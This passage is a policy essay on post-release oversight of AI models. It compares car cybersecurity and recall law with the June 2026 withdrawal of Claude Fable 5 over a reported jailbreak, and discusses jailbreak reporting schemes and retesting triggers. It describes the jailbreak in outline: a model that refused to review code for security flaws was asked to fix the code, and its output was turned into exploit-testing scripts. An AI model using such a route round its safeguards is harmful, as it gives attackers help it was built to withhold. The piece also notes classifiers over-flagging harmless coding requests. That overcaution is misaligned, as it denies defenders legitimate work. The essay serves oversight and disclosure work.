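A model that passes its tests at release may fail them a month later because someone has found a new jailbreak or the developer has changed a classifier. Cars have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. UN Regulation 155 gives manufacturers duties that last as long as any car of the approved type is in use, and American law provides for crash reports and recalls. The one comparable episode for general-purpose AI came in June 2026, when the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market over a reported jailbreak.

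### Duties after approval under Regulation 155

A manufacturer must monitor continually for attacks and vulnerabilities, and keep checking whether its protective measures work against new ones. The text published by UNECE extends this to cars that customers have registered. The manufacturer must be able to use those cars' data and logs to detect attacks, while respecting drivers' privacy and consent. When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define.

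The manufacturer reports at least once a year on what its monitoring found, including new attacks, and confirms that its mitigations still work. The authority checks the report and can demand a remedy. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cyber security management system. It must do so if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. Approvals that depended on the certificate do not end automatically, but the authority can then withdraw them too.

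The manufacturer must also notify the authority of every modification that affects a vehicle's cyber security or the documents supporting the approval. The authority either accepts the change or asks for a further assessment, with new tests if necessary. This rightly leaves the decision about retesting to the authority, although the manufacturer still judges first whether a change affects cyber security.

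Withdrawing an approval mainly affects future sales. Regulation 155 has no procedure for recalling cars that people already own, so those recalls depend on national law.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety agency, has collected crash reports on automated driving and driver assistance since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving and "Level 2" assistance, which controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Companies named in the order must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash had serious consequences. These include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. A company can't wait until it has verified the facts, because even a news story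 counts as notice. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

These reports help NHTSA find safety defects. A manufacturer that identifies a defect must tell the agency and the owners, and then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. If the manufacturer denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate, publish an initial decision, hear from the manufacturer and other interested people, and then order a recall. The manufacturer can contest the order in court.

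The legal test is whether the risk is unreasonable, so NHTSA can act before anyone is hurt. In practice, crashes often start the process. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency began investigating one driver-assistance system after the system was linked to five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others.

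### Whether an altered sign would appear in the reports

NHTSA would probably never receive a crash report for Case A. A camera that only displays the speed limit is not a Level 2 system. Cruise control that follows the camera's reading isn't one either, unless the car is also steering. The manufacturer might therefore have no duty under the order to report even a fatal crash caused by an altered sign.

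Even if the car was steering, a misreading would be reported only if it led to a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Suppose the sign in the earlier example, which causes 80 misreadings a day, stays up for 30 days, and one misreading in 100,000 leads to a reportable crash. The 2,400 misreadings would have only about a 2% chance of producing even one report.

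After a crash, someone would have to connect it with the altered sign, which may be clean again by the time anyone looks. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports, so they seem unlikely to recognise that a pattern on a roadside post was designed to deceive sensors. A published demonstration is more likely to lead to an investigation, since the agency also considers complaints, media reports and incidents without a crash.

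The yearly report under Regulation 155 is more promising because it covers attacks that hurt nobody. But the manufacturer has to detect them, and a single car's log is of little use for this because a camera deceived into reading a sign as 100 records the same value as one that reads a genuine 100 sign.

A manufacturer could learn more from the logs of a whole fleet. In the earlier example, 200 cars with the vulnerable camera pass the sign each day and 80 of them misread it. If each car recorded every disagreement between its camera and its map, the manufacturer would see disagreements at that spot jump from almost none to 40% of passes. If the highway authority had changed the limit, nearly every car would disagree with the old map, whatever camera it had. If only some cars disagree and they all have the same type of camera, that is a good reason to send someone to inspect the sign. Regulation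 155 doesn't specify this kind of analysis, and it would depend on drivers agreeing to share their data.

The developer of a hosted model can search for jailbreaks in whatever logs it has kept. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks. If an attacker had used a jailbreak for 90 days before anyone reported it, the records of the first 60 days would be gone.

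### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

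Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls that barred access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check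 nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The government relented in stages. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

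Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to one known technique, so it provides little evidence of how often the classifier would block variations. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How serious the bypass was

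The government regarded the bypass as serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks, quoted by New Kerala (2026), thought a jailbreak that gave access to a "cyber weapon" could hardly be minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

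The White House may have had another reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were concerned that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. The government has published no evidence of this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were simple and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several weaker models found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic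 tried could do the same.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing software vulnerabilities, denied that it was a bypass. Anthropic had shown her the research paper privately. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes how the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts to test the fixes. Moussouris points out that defenders do this every day.

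Both descriptions of the code can be true, because a script that tests a repair usually has to try the flaw, and an attacker can learn from that script how to exploit it.

On the public evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris have the better argument about added harm, since an attacker could have got the same help from weaker models without a jailbreak. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and it chose who saw the paper. The experiment also used known and planted flaws, so it gave little evidence of whether the same approach would work for the harder discoveries that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the government was entitled to ask for more tests before accepting that.

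Moussouris also predicted that no fix could block this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier blocked the technique but raised more false alarms, which supports her concern. After Fable 5 returned, she objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs.

### The withdrawal compared with a recall

Anthropic itself called the order a recall. It differed from a vehicle recall in almost every respect.

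| | US vehicle recall | Withdrawal of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law on vehicle safety | A 2018 law on export controls |
| Evidence | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk | An official risk evaluation that remains unpublished |
| Effect on users | Most keep driving until the repair | All lost access within hours |
| Remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | A new classifier and promises to the government |

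The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly often for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

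Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law applied at all. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Users who send prompts and read the answers also never receive the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting the model to them. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on the ground that access is not an export.

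The evidence threshold was far lower for Fable 5 than for cars. Five crashes and three deaths led NHTSA to open an investigation, which may not end in a recall. One report, with no publicly documented harm, was enough to remove Fable 5 three days after release. Some difference is reasonable, because a regulator who waits for a series of attacks gives the attacker time to carry them out. But as Anthropic argued, no frontier model could stay on sale if any narrow jailbreak were sufficient grounds for removal.

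The secrecy is harder to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, without a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor anyone else could check that evaluation. A vehicle manufacturer would have seen NHTSA's initial decision and had a chance to answer it.

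The order was also badly matched to the problem. An American could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreigner, and the letter did nothing to prevent that. The suspension also cut off defenders and many people who used Fable 5 for unrelated work. A British member of parliament said hospitals were among the users. Anthropic already had classifiers that recognised cyber requests, so a narrower order could have required it to send all such requests to an older model until it repaired the safeguards. A broad order is easier to justify if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused any fix, but the two sides give conflicting accounts of that Friday, and there is no public record of the calls.

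Anthropic's remedy, a new classifier, was quick and covered every user of the returning model, whereas some owners never take a recalled car to a garage. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Lutnick's published terms, quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), were general ones, such as addressing security risks and telling the government about malicious activity. Another developer could not work out from them what to repair to avoid the same treatment.

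Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* also takes the episode as a sign that the country needs more stable rules. The speed of the shutdown strengthens the case for both. No authority could take every car of one model off the road in an evening, so vehicle law has less need to guard against hasty orders.

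### How researchers report jailbreaks

Amazon could take its finding to the White House, but most researchers have no such option. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed.

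Meta and SpaceXAI, like Google, exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from answering, because a record that the developer knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

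The Fable 5 episode led to a better reporting scheme. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The scheme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm in one product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why cyber reports get better treatment than reports about weapons.

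They want four changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers inform governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers should publish their grading criteria, accept reports year-round, and regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement among its members to share these, though outsiders can't tell how much the members use it.

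Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house as a longer-term measure. It would receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time. Researchers would stay silent for a limited period while developers made repairs, and could then publish and collect a bounty. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Software security has had a comparable body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process.

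A clearing house would build up a dangerous collection of working jailbreaks, which would need strong protection. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also has some stake in how the system develops. Even so, the proposal would have addressed the main problem in June, because Anthropic and the government would have received the same report at the same time, with a severity grade that neither had chosen.

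### Changes that should trigger new tests

The repair to Fable 5 also needed testing. Anthropic left the model in place but changed which requests its safeguards blocked, so earlier measurements no longer applied exactly to the product. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards.

AI developers change their products far more often than car makers do. An expert search of 80 hours takes one person two working weeks, so a developer that adjusted its classifiers every week would never finish testing one version before releasing the next. Two levels of testing would make more sense. A quick check would automatically rerun known jailbreaks and a set of legitimate requests, and a full test would add a new search by experts.

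| Event | Quick check | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier becomes stricter | Yes | Only if the quick check finds a problem |
| A safeguard becomes weaker or disappears | Yes | Yes |
| The model gains tools, or accepts a new kind of input | Yes | Yes |
| A restricted ability becomes available to many more customers | Yes | Yes, with an audit of the vetting |
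| Someone publishes a jailbreak of another model | Yes | Only if it works here too |
| A change to the app's appearance | No | No |

If a developer makes 20 updates and each lets through another 0.5% of attacks, the total increase is 10 percentage points, although no single update looks alarming. Each quick check should therefore compare the product with the last version that passed a full test. The regulator should also require a full test at fixed intervals, because attackers keep learning even when the product stays the same.

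A developer should install an urgent repair first and test it afterwards. If a universal jailbreak is spreading, for example, delaying a new classifier to test it would leave a known vulnerability open. For other changes, Regulation 155 offers a sensible division of work, in which the developer notifies the regulator, who decides whether to ask for more tests. A published list of triggers would leave the developer less room to decide that a change doesn't matter.

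### Weights that nobody can call back

Withdrawal works only while the developer controls access. Lawfare observes that policymakers may be unable to fix a problem in an open-weight model after its release. A vehicle recall also depends on owners' cooperation, but most owners want safe cars, whereas the attacker in Case B wants the flaw and would ignore a request to delete the model.

Some measures remain. The developer can stop offering the download and ask other sites to remove their copies, which may slow people who don't yet have one. Companies that run the model for customers on their own servers can add classifiers and monitoring, and a regulator can order them to do so. Software makers can also use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers discover them. This last measure may do the most good because it helps even against people who already have a copy.

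None of this restores the original robustness claim. A more cautious developer could offer a model only on its own servers for the first few months and publish the weights later. Outside researchers would have time to find serious problems while the developer could still withdraw the model. The delay would frustrate people who need to run the model privately, and a few months without a serious finding would not prove the model safe. But if a report like Amazon's had arrived two days after a release of open weights, the developer could not have withdrawn them, even in response to a government letter.

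The eighth line of the draft requirement is:

> *After release, the developer shall monitor for jailbreaks, keep the records needed to trace their use, and accept reports from anyone throughout the year. Within five days of confirming a jailbreak that gives serious help with cyberattacks, it shall inform the regulator and other affected developers. Each year it shall report on attacks and on whether its safeguards still work. The regulator shall list the changes that require new tests. It may order the developer to repair, restrict or withdraw the product, but shall choose the narrowest measure that prevents the harm, and shall give the developer its evidence, its legal basis and the conditions for lifting the order in writing. In an emergency it may act first and give these reasons within three days. Before releasing weights, the developer shall complete every test and publish what it will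 do if someone later finds a serious flaw.*
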